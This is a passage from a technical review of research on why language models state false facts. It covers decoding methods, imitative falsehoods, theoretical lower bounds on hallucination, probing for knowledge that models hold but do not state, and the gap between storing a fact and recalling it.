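where $p$ is the starting value, $\lambda$ is a decay factor and $\omega$ is a floor. The count restarts after every full stop. With $p = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\omega = 0.3$, the threshold is 0.9 at the first token and 0.59 at the fifth, and it reaches the floor at the twelfth.

The next table applies these settings to the painter's year of birth. It assumes that each word is one token and that the model's probabilities for the year are the same wherever the year appears in the sentence.

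| Position of the year | Threshold | Years that can be drawn | Chance of 1961 | Chance of 1962 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 2, after "In" | 0.81 | 1961, 1962, 1960 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Token 6, after "The painter was born in" | 0.53 | 1961, 1962 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Token 12 or later | 0.30 | 1961 | 1 | 0 |

If the painter was born in 1961, placing the year later in the sentence makes the text more accurate. A year near the start still gets a wide nucleus, because the method sets the nucleus size by position, regardless of whether the next token states a fact.

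Lee and colleagues tested these settings on a base model with 1.3 billion parameters. Error is again the share of names missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. Diversity is the number of distinct four-token sequences across ten continuations of a prompt, relative to their length.

| Decoding method | Error | Diversity | Texts ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.9% | 0.05 | 33.1% |
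| Factual-nucleus | 42.1% | 0.55 | 7.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 52.4% | 0.88 | 0.2% |

Factual-nucleus sampling removed 10.3 of the 12.5 points of error that separate nucleus sampling from greedy decoding and kept more than half the diversity. The restart and the floor mainly prevent loops. With the decay alone, error was 41.1%, but 30.7% of texts ended in a loop. Restarting the threshold at each sentence cut the share of looping texts to 10.3%, and the floor cut it to 7.1%. A floor of 0.7 raised diversity to 0.78 but also raised error to 46.2%.

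This approach could lower the error only to roughly 39.9%, the rate for greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues reduced it much further by changing the model. They trained it further on Wikipedia, adding each article's title to its sentences so that a sentence about "he" still named its subject. They also made it learn only from the second half of each sentence, where the facts tend to be. With the same factual-nucleus settings, the error fell from 42.1% to 23.6%.

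### Predicting where uncertainty signals an error

A word's position in the sentence and the shape of the model's distribution are both rough guides to where facts appear. A model may spread its probability widely at the start of a sentence, where many continuations are acceptable, and just as widely before a screenwriter's name, where only one or two are correct. In *REAL Sampling*, Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to tell these cases apart by estimating how uncertain an ideal model would be.

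They measured uncertainty as the entropy of the next-token distribution in Pythia models of several sizes, all trained on the same text. Where the larger models are much more certain than the smaller ones, the uncertainty is mostly due to missing knowledge. Where all sizes are about equally uncertain, many continuations are probably acceptable. The researchers trained a small model with 70 million parameters to predict the curve of entropy against size for any context, including the level it would approach for an infinitely large model. The excess of the generating model's predicted entropy over that level, $d$, sets the nucleus threshold:

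$$p = e^{-d/T}$$

In this formula, $T$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and diversity and is separate from the sampling temperature. With $T = 2$, an excess of 0 gives a threshold of 1, which allows every token. An excess of 1 gives 0.61, and an excess of 2 gives 0.37.

On automatic measures, REAL sampling was more accurate than ordinary nucleus sampling at the same level of diversity. The human evaluation was less clear. Two workers compared continuations of each of 100 prompts, generated by a 6.9-billion-parameter model. They rated REAL sampling as more factual than nucleus sampling in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, with ties in 53.5%. Chang and colleagues do not mark this difference as significant, though they do mark the preference for REAL sampling in overall quality (29.5% against 17%). REAL sampling combined with contrastive decoding, which compares a strong model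 with a weaker one, was rated significantly more factual than nucleus sampling, but so was contrastive decoding alone.

Chang and colleagues note that a model with 70 million parameters cannot store facts such as how many screenwriters a film had. They suggest that it learns more general patterns, such as that fewer next words are plausible in a name than at the start of a clause. Forecasting models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters worked about equally well, which fits that explanation.

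Chang and colleagues also proved that if the forecast of excess entropy is accurate and the model's top tokens are correct, the threshold is at most the ideal one raised to the power $1/T$. At $T = 1$, it therefore never admits more than the ideal set of tokens. The human evaluation used $T = 2$, so if the ideal threshold were 0.5, the actual one could be as high as about 0.71. A more important limit is that the proof assumes the top tokens are correct, which is untrue for many false claims.

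### When the first word or the leading word is wrong

Delayed beam search and factual-nucleus sampling both put the most randomness at the start of a sentence, which is where the model answers yes or no in the questions about prime numbers. A decoder that samples "No" and then searches for the most probable continuation will favor a fluent explanation of why a prime number is not prime. The same can happen when a sentence opens with a date, a name or a phrase such as "The only survivor". Less random sampling after the opening makes the rest of the sentence more likely to fit it, which helps only if the opening is true.

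Reducing randomness at the first word does not solve the problem either, as Zhang and colleagues' results with greedy decoding show. If a false answer has the highest probability, a narrower nucleus makes the model more likely to choose it, as in the painter example if the true year is 1962. Lee and colleagues found such errors in greedy text from their largest model, which attributed the novel on which the film *The Best of Me* is based to Gayle Forman, who writes similar books, instead of Nicholas Sparks.

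More randomness can increase or reduce hallucinations, depending on the questions. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared decoding methods on questions from five fields. The questions were chosen because ChatGPT answered them inconsistently. Methods that increase diversity produced more hallucinations in professional fields, while greedy decoding produced more in open-ended ones.

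A decoder can also look ahead before choosing a word. The method in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (Ahmed and Singh, 2026) estimates how uncertain the next several tokens would be after each serious candidate, and adjusts that candidate's probability accordingly. It is meant to address small errors in a model's distribution, which can accumulate. For a fixed error per token, the worst-case bound on the mismatch between the uncertainty of generated text and that of human text grows roughly with the length to the power of 1.5. The method did better than top-k, nucleus and min-p sampling on creative writing, summaries and school mathematics. These tasks do not test recall of facts, and the method would not necessarily reject a false opening, because the explanation that follows can be perfectly predictable.

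Checking claims before the text builds on them addresses the problem more directly. *The Hallucination Snowball* studied this in systems where several AI agents pass their work along a chain. When the agents' output was checked against retrieved documents at each handover, 16.2% of the false claims survived, compared with 58.4% when the same check was done only at the end. The final check alone was only 2.3 percentage points better than no check. A check at the first handover could have caught 75% of the errors, but by the last handover 89% had escaped detection.

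## False claims that come from the learned distribution

A well-trained model can still rank a false claim above the true one. Its training text may repeat the falsehood more often than the truth, or may not contain enough information for the model to infer the truth. Either way, this is a distribution error, and changing the sampler does not correct the ranking.

### Falsehoods that people often write

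*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) introduced the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that a model learns because people often write them. Its 817 questions are ones that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, and they span 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through the digestive system, but in a popular story, a watermelon grows in the stomach.

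The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. One explanation is that larger models more closely reproduce the frequencies in their training text, including those of popular errors. The test's design probably widened the gap between large and small models. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, which favoured small models that said little of substance. The researchers had also dropped many candidate questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, although truthfulness also fell with size in other model families.

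That finding described base models from around 2021. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) found that the base model did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, but much better after post-training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* likewise credits post-training with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

Suppose 55% of the texts that answer a certain question repeat a myth, 35% give the true answer, and the rest give other false answers. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives the true answer in 35% of its samples at temperature 1, but with greedy decoding it repeats the myth every time.

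A frequent association can have the same effect even if nobody wrote the false claim down. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to get there too. Under the paper's assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer are roughly at least

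$$\frac{P(y_s \mid x)}{P(y^* \mid x)} \gtrsim \frac{\pi_s}{\pi^*} \cdot \frac{q_s}{q^*}$$

Here $y_s$ is the wrong answer, $y^*$ is the correct one, and $x$ is the prompt. $\pi_s$ and $\pi^*$ measure how common each association was in training, and $q_s$ and $q^*$ measure how strongly each leads to its answer. If the misleading association is three times as common and equally strong, the wrong answer is about three times as probable. Sampling then produces the wrong answer about 75% of the time, and greedy decoding always produces it.

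The theorem assumes that the details of the prompt do not shift the balance between the two associations. This is close to assuming that the model fails to use the decisive detail, so the theorem explains what follows from that failure but not how often it occurs. In Hu and colleagues' test of 500 everyday questions of this kind, the models usually used the decisive detail, with error rates of 3.6% for a Gemini model, 8.8% for a GPT model, 16.2% for a Claude model and 36.4% for a DeepSeek model.

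### Facts that no pattern predicts

The other source of distribution errors is missing information. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. Nothing else about a person determines their birthday, so a model cannot infer a birthday it has not read.

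Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on how often a base model invents facts of this kind. They made conditions easy for the model:

- Every training document is true and contains at most one fact.
- The documents are independent draws from an unchanging distribution of language.
- False claims vastly outnumber true ones.
- Given the training data, all claims that do not appear there are equally likely to be true.
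- The model writes freely, without a prompt.

"Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" gives the example of a post reporting that someone ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. Millions of such posts would be plausible, but few are true, and many of the true ones appear only once in the training data.

Facts that appear only once in the training set help estimate how much is missing from it. If we remove one document at random, its fact is new to the remaining documents exactly when it appeared once in the full set. The share of documents whose fact appears only once is therefore a good estimate of how often the next document would contain a fact absent from the training data. Statisticians call this the Good–Turing estimate.

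The bound also depends on calibration, which has a special meaning here. Kalai and Vempala group claims to which the model gives similar probability and compare those probabilities with the claims' average frequency in the language. With at least 99% probability over the world and the training set,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge m - c - \frac{300F}{E} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $m$ is the share of facts that appear once, $c$ is the miscalibration, $F$ and $E$ are the numbers of true and false claims, and $n$ is the number of documents. The last two terms are tiny when the training set is large and false claims are numerous enough. If half of all lunch posts reported something that appeared once, about half of the lunch posts from a calibrated model would be false.

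A calibrated model has to give the claims absent from its training data about as much total probability as they have in the language, roughly $m$. Nearly all of these claims are false, and the model cannot distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that probability goes to false claims.

No general proof could make this lower bound on the hallucination rate much higher. Kalai and Vempala describe a procedure that repeats a random training fact with probability $1-m$ and otherwise produces a random unseen claim. It would make a poor language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most $m$.

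The theorem does not cover arithmetic, where a model can learn the rule. It also does not explain invented references to books and articles, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, because real references usually appear many times in catalogues, CVs and other papers. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may lack the capacity to store all the real references.

### From recognising valid answers to producing them

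*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to other kinds of error and to models that answer prompts. It starts from a set of plausible texts, each either valid or erroneous. "I don't know" can count as valid. The training distribution $p$ gives probability only to valid texts. The generative error rate is the total probability that the model's distribution $\hat{p}$ gives to erroneous texts.

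The paper compares generation with an easier task, which is deciding whether a given text is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in training, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as the classifier. It labels a text valid if it gives that text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of possible errors. The theorem, for the case without prompts, is

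$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where err is the generative error rate, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the misclassification rate on the "is it valid?" task, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid texts. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model's own texts exceed the threshold and how often training texts do.

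The proof considers the classifier's two kinds of mistake:

1. It labels an erroneous text valid. Each such text makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model must have given it a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. Its contribution to the generative error rate is therefore more than twice its contribution to the misclassification rate.
2. It labels a valid text erroneous. Twice the misclassification from these texts equals the share of training text below the threshold. The model's own output falls below the threshold equally often, give or take $\delta$. At most $|\mathcal{V}|$ of the texts there are valid, each with a probability of at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so together they account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the output. The rest is errors.

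Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

Ordinary training tends to make $\delta$ small, for much the same reason that it calibrates base models over claims. If $\delta$ is not zero, scaling the probability of every text above the threshold slightly up or down by the same factor would reduce the training loss.

With prompts, the ratio $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ becomes the largest number of valid answers to any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous answers to any prompt. The proof does not depend on the model producing one word at a time, so the errors it predicts differ from those that build up after a badly chosen word.

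Classification can fail because facts are missing or because the model represents the task poorly. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it makes the same prediction after "She lost it and was completely out of" as after "He lost it and was completely out of." If "her mind" is the only valid ending to the first and "his mind" to the second, the model must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counts the letters in a word by spelling it out, while DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The two models presumably learned from similar data, so V3's errors probably came from how it represented the task.

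### The birthday example

Suppose the training data never mention a certain person's birthday, and people who answer such questions always give a date. The best a model can do is give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. Every date's probability is slightly below that, so the classifier labels them all as errors. Its misclassification rate is 1/2 because the correct date makes up half of the test.

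The valid answers are the correct date and "I don't know", so the ratio is 2/364. No answer exceeds the threshold in either the model's output or the true distribution, so $\delta$ is 0. The theorem gives a generative error rate of at least $1 - 2/364$, or 99.5%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

For a whole population of birthdays, the paper proves that, with at least 99% probability,

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

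where $N$ is the number of training examples and $s$ is the share of them that give a birthday mentioned only once. If $s$ is 20% and $N$ is 100 million, a model with $\delta = 0$ must be wrong at least 18.0% of the time. The paper also constructs a calibrated model whose error rate would be at most 20.1%, so the bound is close to the best possible. The version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), starts its proof from the same Good–Turing estimate.

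The errors behind the 20% figure occur on birthdays that the model has never seen. A model can memorise a birthday it has seen once, and the constructed model does. Birthdays seen once only help to estimate how often questions about unseen ones will come up. The figure assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training data mention them. If users asked about obscure people more often than that, the model would make more errors.

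### What the theorems say about decoding

Both theorems bound the total probability that the model gives to errors, which is the error rate when sampling at temperature 1 with no cut-off. Any other decoder changes the distribution, and the new one may not be calibrated.

The 2025 inequality still holds for the new distribution, but its lower bound on the error rate may be too low to be informative. For a birthday the model has never seen, greedy decoding outputs one date with probability 1, and that date is right once in 365 times. This raises $\delta$ to 0.997 and pushes the lower bound just below zero, but the error rate is still 364/365.

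How much greedy decoding helps depends on what the model has learned:

| Question | Wrong when sampling at temperature 1 | Wrong under greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Popular myth (myth 0.55, truth 0.35) | 65% | 100% |
| Year of birth, partly known (the fully calibrated painter example) | 72.7% | 60% |
| Birthday never seen | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Cut-offs can help much more when the model chooses its own subject. In the simple procedure that Kalai and Vempala describe, suppose $m$ is 0.2. The facts from the training data then have a total probability of 0.8, and each of them is far more probable than any single unseen claim. Nucleus sampling with $p = 0.8$ would keep exactly the training facts and remove every hallucination. But the model could then only repeat facts from its training data, and the cut-off would not help a user who asked about a person whose birthday was missing from that data.

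For that user, only abstention avoids the error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that a system would never hallucinate if it answered only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise said "I don't know". By the theorem, such a system cannot be calibrated in the way a base model is. In its summary of the paper, which has the same title, OpenAI therefore rejects the view that hallucinations are inevitable, but accepts that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that a model could find.

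### Experiments with rare facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested these relationships by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on lists of film facts such as actor, title, director and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. This result is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose, but it shows that $m$ alone does not predict the hallucination rate.

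They then fine-tuned four older models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies, and repeated a small part of the training data to make a model miscalibrated on purpose. For the smallest T5 model, with 27.65% of the facts seen once, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training cut hallucination by roughly 40%. Its accuracy when completing a prompt such as "[Name]'s birthday is" stayed about the same. Without the repetition, accuracy kept improving slowly but hallucination remained high.

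The effect of timing varied by model. Late repetition also helped the larger T5 model but made both GPT-2 models hallucinate more. Early repetition improved the GPT-2 models by 8–10% but had no effect on T5. Repeating examples at both stages had little or no effect on any of the models.

The results are probably mixed because the theorem only sets a minimum rate of false claims. Miscalibration lowers that minimum but doesn't necessarily lower the actual rate, because a model that gives a false claim too much probability is also miscalibrated. The repetition helps when it moves probability from unseen claims to facts the model has read. Miao and Kearns warn that the model may then bring up the repeated facts too often.

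### Do the errors depend on calibration?

If calibration causes hallucination, a model might avoid it by being uncalibrated. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved in May 2026 that under similar assumptions this works only if the model stops saying anything new. They call the total probability of statements outside the training data the innovation rate. A model with an innovation rate of zero cannot hallucinate, because the training data are all true. For any other model, with probability at least $1-\epsilon$,

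$$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \text{innovation rate} \times \left(1 - \frac{K}{\epsilon U}\right)$$

where $K$ is the largest possible number of true statements and $U$ is the number of statements not in the training data. If $K/U$ is one in a million and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, at least 99.99% of the model's new statements are false.

This result covers decoding more fully than the earlier ones because it holds for any output distribution that depends only on the training data, including those produced by low-temperature or greedy decoding. In this setting, a decoder can reduce hallucination only by making the output less novel.

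The new bound also does not weaken as the training set grows, whereas one of Kalai and Vempala's bounds does unless they assume something about how probability spreads over unseen facts. But when Das and Srivastava restate their result in terms of missing facts, as the earlier theorem does, they have to divide by $K+1$. With a million true statements and 20% of the probability on missing facts, the lower bound on the hallucination rate is then at most 0.00002%. The restated bound shows that more data cannot bring the rate to zero in this setting, but it gives almost no information about the size of the rate.

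Das and Srivastava experimented only with small models trained on 2,350 customer reviews. A person and four language models judged whether each new text could be a review, but a text can pass that test without being true. Innovation and hallucination rates rose together, though they leave open whether this relationship holds for modern language models.

Another theorem applies even to facts that the model has seen, and so might explain invented references. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, consider a model that reads every true claim in training but has limited memory. It scores claims and accepts those above a threshold. If true claims are rare and the model accepts all of them, the share of false claims that it also accepts is at least

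$$\beta \ge e^{-R}$$

where $R$ is the information retained per fact, measured in units of about 1.44 bits. With 2 bits per fact, the model accepts at least a quarter of all false claims. In the birthday example this would be about 91 wrong dates per person. Reducing the share to one in a thousand takes about 10 bits per fact. A stricter threshold rejects more false claims but also some true ones, so abstention has a cost when memory is short.

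Learning general rules uses memory that a model also needs for individual facts. Xu and colleagues trained small models on artificial facts about how entities are related and on rules for combining those facts. Models that had to learn 6,400 rules generally accepted more false claims than models of the same size that had to learn 16 or 256, although the number of facts was the same. The problem mostly disappeared in larger models.

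### Objections to the assumptions

Real training data contain errors, documents with many facts, and several wordings for each claim. The usual argument for leaving these complications out of a lower-bound proof is that they can only add errors. Das and Srivastava defend their own simplifications this way, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* predicts that noisy data will raise the error rate. This is plausible for false training data, but nobody has proved it for every simplification. Kalai and Vempala concede that real-world conditions could also lower the minimum hallucination rate, for instance if documents with several facts make models less likely to hallucinate.

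The assumption that all unseen claims are equally likely to be true is more doubtful. If someone eats the same lunch every day, a model can learn the pattern, and knowing a person's star sign narrows their birthday to about 30 dates. Kalai and Vempala allow some claims to be up to $r$ times as likely as the average unseen claim, but the bound weakens as $r$ grows. The theorems are therefore strongest for arbitrary facts.

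In the framework Das and Srivastava use, a fact is any statement that the source of the training data could produce. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia does not contain, even if it was true. Kalai and Vempala avoid part of this problem by excluding facts that follow from a rule. For example, a model can correctly state that 17 is less than 124,398 without guessing, even if the statement is new.

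A calibrated model need not make errors. Xu and colleagues note that a model would be perfectly calibrated in the ordinary sense, and never wrong, if it gave every true claim a probability of 1 and every false claim a probability of 0. Errors come from calibration combined with missing information, so more training data or a search tool can reduce them.

The theorems about calibrated models describe base models, but most people use post-trained ones, which are often poorly calibrated. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* separately attributes the errors that survive post-training to tests, most of which give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

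## Facts a model stores but does not state

A model can rank a false claim first even when it stores information that favours the true one. That information can be present earlier in the computation, or affect the output under another prompt, without making the true answer probable for the question asked. This is a distribution error for the prompt tested, but more training text may not help because the model already stores the fact.

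### Ranking answers from inside the network

Gekhman and colleagues measured this gap by defining knowledge as the ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones. In their framework, set out by Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, a model's knowledge of the answer to a question $q$ is

$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{(a,\tilde{a}) \in \Omega} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde{a})\right]$$

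where $\Omega$ contains every pair of a correct answer $a$ and a wrong answer $\tilde{a}$, and $S$ is any method of scoring answers with the model. $K_q$ is the share of pairs that the method ranks correctly. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its internal activations ranks answers better than every score based on its output probabilities.

The researchers tried three output-based scores: the probability of producing the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when asked to check it. For the internal score, they trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer computes as the model processes a question and an answer.

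The researchers tested instruction-trained versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The roughly 1,700 questions asked whom a person is married to, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. For each question, each model gave one greedy answer and 1,000 answers sampled at temperature 1. Another language model judged these answers against a reference answer. When the reference answer was not among the samples, the researchers added it.

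The classifier beat the best output-based score for every model and type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. If the classifier ranked 70% of pairs correctly and the best output-based score 50%, for example, the relative gap would be 40%. The best output-based score always came from asking the model to check an answer, so the models were better at recognising correct answers than at producing them.

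The table shows Gemma's scores when it was asked which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct | Probability of producing it | Probability of judging it correct | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
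| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The classifier ranks all eight pairs correctly, which counts as full knowledge because the measure depends only on the order of the answers. But it gives even "Volvo Buses" less than a 50% chance of being correct, and it scores "Volvo" only slightly higher than "BMW Group".

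For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the true answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. The figure was 7.2% when the reference answer also had to have a probability below 1%. An answer with a probability of 0.3% would appear at least once in 95% of sets of 1,000 samples, so most of these true answers were probably less likely than that.

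Gekhman and colleagues also used the scores to choose one answer per question:

| Method of choosing | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most frequent sample | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Classifier's favourite sample | 23.7% |
| Classifier's favourite, with the true answer added | 32.0% |
| A correct sample whenever there is one | 44.3% |

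With random sampling, these models scored about 8 points lower than with greedy decoding. Choosing the most probable text among the samples scored only 1.1 points higher than greedy decoding, so missing a more probable answer explains little of greedy decoding's remaining error. Adding the true answer to the candidates raised the classifier's score by another 8.3 points. This is not a usable method, because it requires knowing the answer, but it shows how often the samples lacked a correct answer that the classifier would have chosen. The last row includes lucky guesses, since 1,000 sampled names will sometimes include the right one by chance.

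### Whether the classifier reads knowledge or adds it

A classifier learns from labelled examples, so some of its success could come from those examples instead of the model. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test. For marriages, they also made sure that nobody named in a training question was the answer to a test question, or the reverse. So the classifier could not have learned the maker of the Volvo B58 from its training set. It also did almost as well with 1,000 training questions as with 2,000, which would be surprising if it depended on accumulating facts.

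Each training question contributed one correct and one wrong answer, and the researchers used only questions the model had answered correctly under greedy decoding. If they had also included questions whose answers the model had not stored, the classifier might have learned to detect whether an answer was stored, which would not help it rank answers to the same question.

But the way they chose the examples may have introduced another cue. Every correct training answer matched the dataset's reference wording exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled from the model at temperature 2. In the test, the added true answers also came from the dataset, and the competing answers came from the model. The classifier could have learned how names are usually written in the dataset and so favoured the added answers. Comparing it with a classifier given only the text of each answer would show how much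 this matters.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness on new data at least as well as classifiers trained on hidden states.

They also built a test with fewer such cues. The task was to determine whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and each of the others differed from a valid one by one change in meaning. A Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters answered "YES" every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A classifier trained on its hidden states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one in 96% of comparisons, even for logical structures that were not in the classifier's training data.

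Most of this information was also present in the model's output logits. The "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit was larger for the valid conclusion in 89% of comparisons between a valid and an invalid one. But the "YES" logit was always higher than the "NO" logit, even for invalid conclusions. Subtracting a constant from the difference, fitted on other logical structures, raised accuracy to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect and raised accuracy to 82%. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the classifier ranked conclusions less than one percentage point better than the logits did.

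Subtracting a constant can reverse the order of the two answers, which changing the temperature cannot do. So anyone who corrects for a model's general preference for one answer can recover some apparently hidden knowledge from the output probabilities.

However, this correction cannot explain the 40% gap. Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question, so a general tendency to judge answers correct would raise every answer's score without changing the order. The gap must come from information that the output-based scores lacked, from cues in the wording, or from both. The classifier may also work only for similar questions, since the researchers trained and tested it on the same four types. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that classifiers of this kind generalise only between tasks that need similar skills.

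### Storing a fact and recalling it

Another way to look for unstated facts is to change the prompt and see whether the model can produce them. This needs no classifier and also works on commercial models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models this way on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

A fact counts as stored here if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it probably learned from. One test gives the model the opening of a Wikipedia article and stops just before the fact. For example, an article about the Scottish band Love and Money stops after saying that three former members of Friends Again formed the band "along with bassist", and the model has to supply the name Bobby Paterson. A second test uses the same text but ends with a question. In both tests, the models answered without reasoning first, so that they could not work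 out the answer from other facts.

Recall has four tests, all without the article. Two questions ask for the bassist in different words, and two reverse the direction by asking which band Paterson formed with the three musicians. The models answered every question eight times at temperature 1. If $c$ answers are correct and $i$ are incorrect, the grade is $g = c/(c+i)$, and a model passes with a grade above 0.5. In symbols,

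$$\text{stored: } \exists q \in E_f,\ g(q) > 0.5 \qquad \text{recalled: } \forall q \in Q_f,\ g(q) > 0.5$$

where $E_f$ is the pair of storage tests for a fact $f$ and $Q_f$ is the set of four recall questions. Passing one storage test is enough, but recall requires passing all four questions.

The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model, but a growing share of the remaining errors concerned facts that the model did store.

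The definitions create part of the gap between storage and recall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing any test in any context, and the results are independent. It would count as storing 99% of the facts ($1 - 0.1^2$) but recalling only 66% ($0.9^4$). Real results for the same fact are not independent, which makes this effect smaller. There is also a gap when each direction is scored separately, without combining all four questions. GPT-5 passed both questions in the article's direction for 82.9% of the facts it stored, and both reverse questions for 74%.

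Whether a model passes a recall test also depends on the pass mark. In the painter example, greedy decoding always gives 1961. If that year is correct, the model would still usually fail a test that requires more than half of its samples to be right, because the year's probability is only 0.40. Some failures of recall may therefore be decoding errors.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. It recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the most visited pages, but only 63.3% of those from the least visited. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for 12 of the 13 models, but this disadvantage disappeared when the models could choose from four options. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models store the connection in both directions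 but have trouble producing it in one. However, the options also make the task easier, since a model can sometimes choose correctly by ruling out the others.

These results are compatible with the proofs that models must make errors about facts missing from their training data, because Calderon and colleagues deliberately chose facts that were probably in that data.

### How reasoning helps a model recall

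When the models reasoned before answering, the strongest ones failed to recall only 11% to 12% of the facts. By reasoning, models trained to do so recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that they could not recall directly, compared with less than 20% of the facts they did not store. These recovery rates do not subtract the facts that models could recall directly but lost when they reasoned, so the net improvement is somewhat smaller.

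Reasoning may make a model's answers more varied, which could explain why at least one is more likely to be correct. A model that gave the same wrong answer eight times might now give several different answers and be right twice by luck, but variety alone cannot make it right seven times out of eight.

Calderon and colleagues used this difference to test whether reasoning helps mainly by making answers more varied. For each question, they used the share of correct answers to estimate whether a new set of eight would probably include at least a given number of correct ones. They then counted the questions that met each standard, from one correct answer to nearly all. If variety were the main cause, reasoning should raise the counts at low standards and leave them unchanged or lower them at high standards. In the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models, and in Gemini 2.5 Pro, reasoning raised the counts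 at both, so the answers had become more consistently correct.

The results were different for Gemma 3, whose developers had not specially trained it to reason in this way. When prompted to think step by step, its three larger versions answered more questions correctly at least once, but fewer consistently. More varied answers could therefore explain Gemma 3's gains. GPT-4.1, which also reasoned only because of the prompt, improved slightly on both measures.

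A model might also work out the answer from other facts. Calderon and colleagues consider this less likely, because their questions need only one fact and reasoning helped far more when the model stored that fact. But a model that does not store a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it, so the comparison does not rule out inference.

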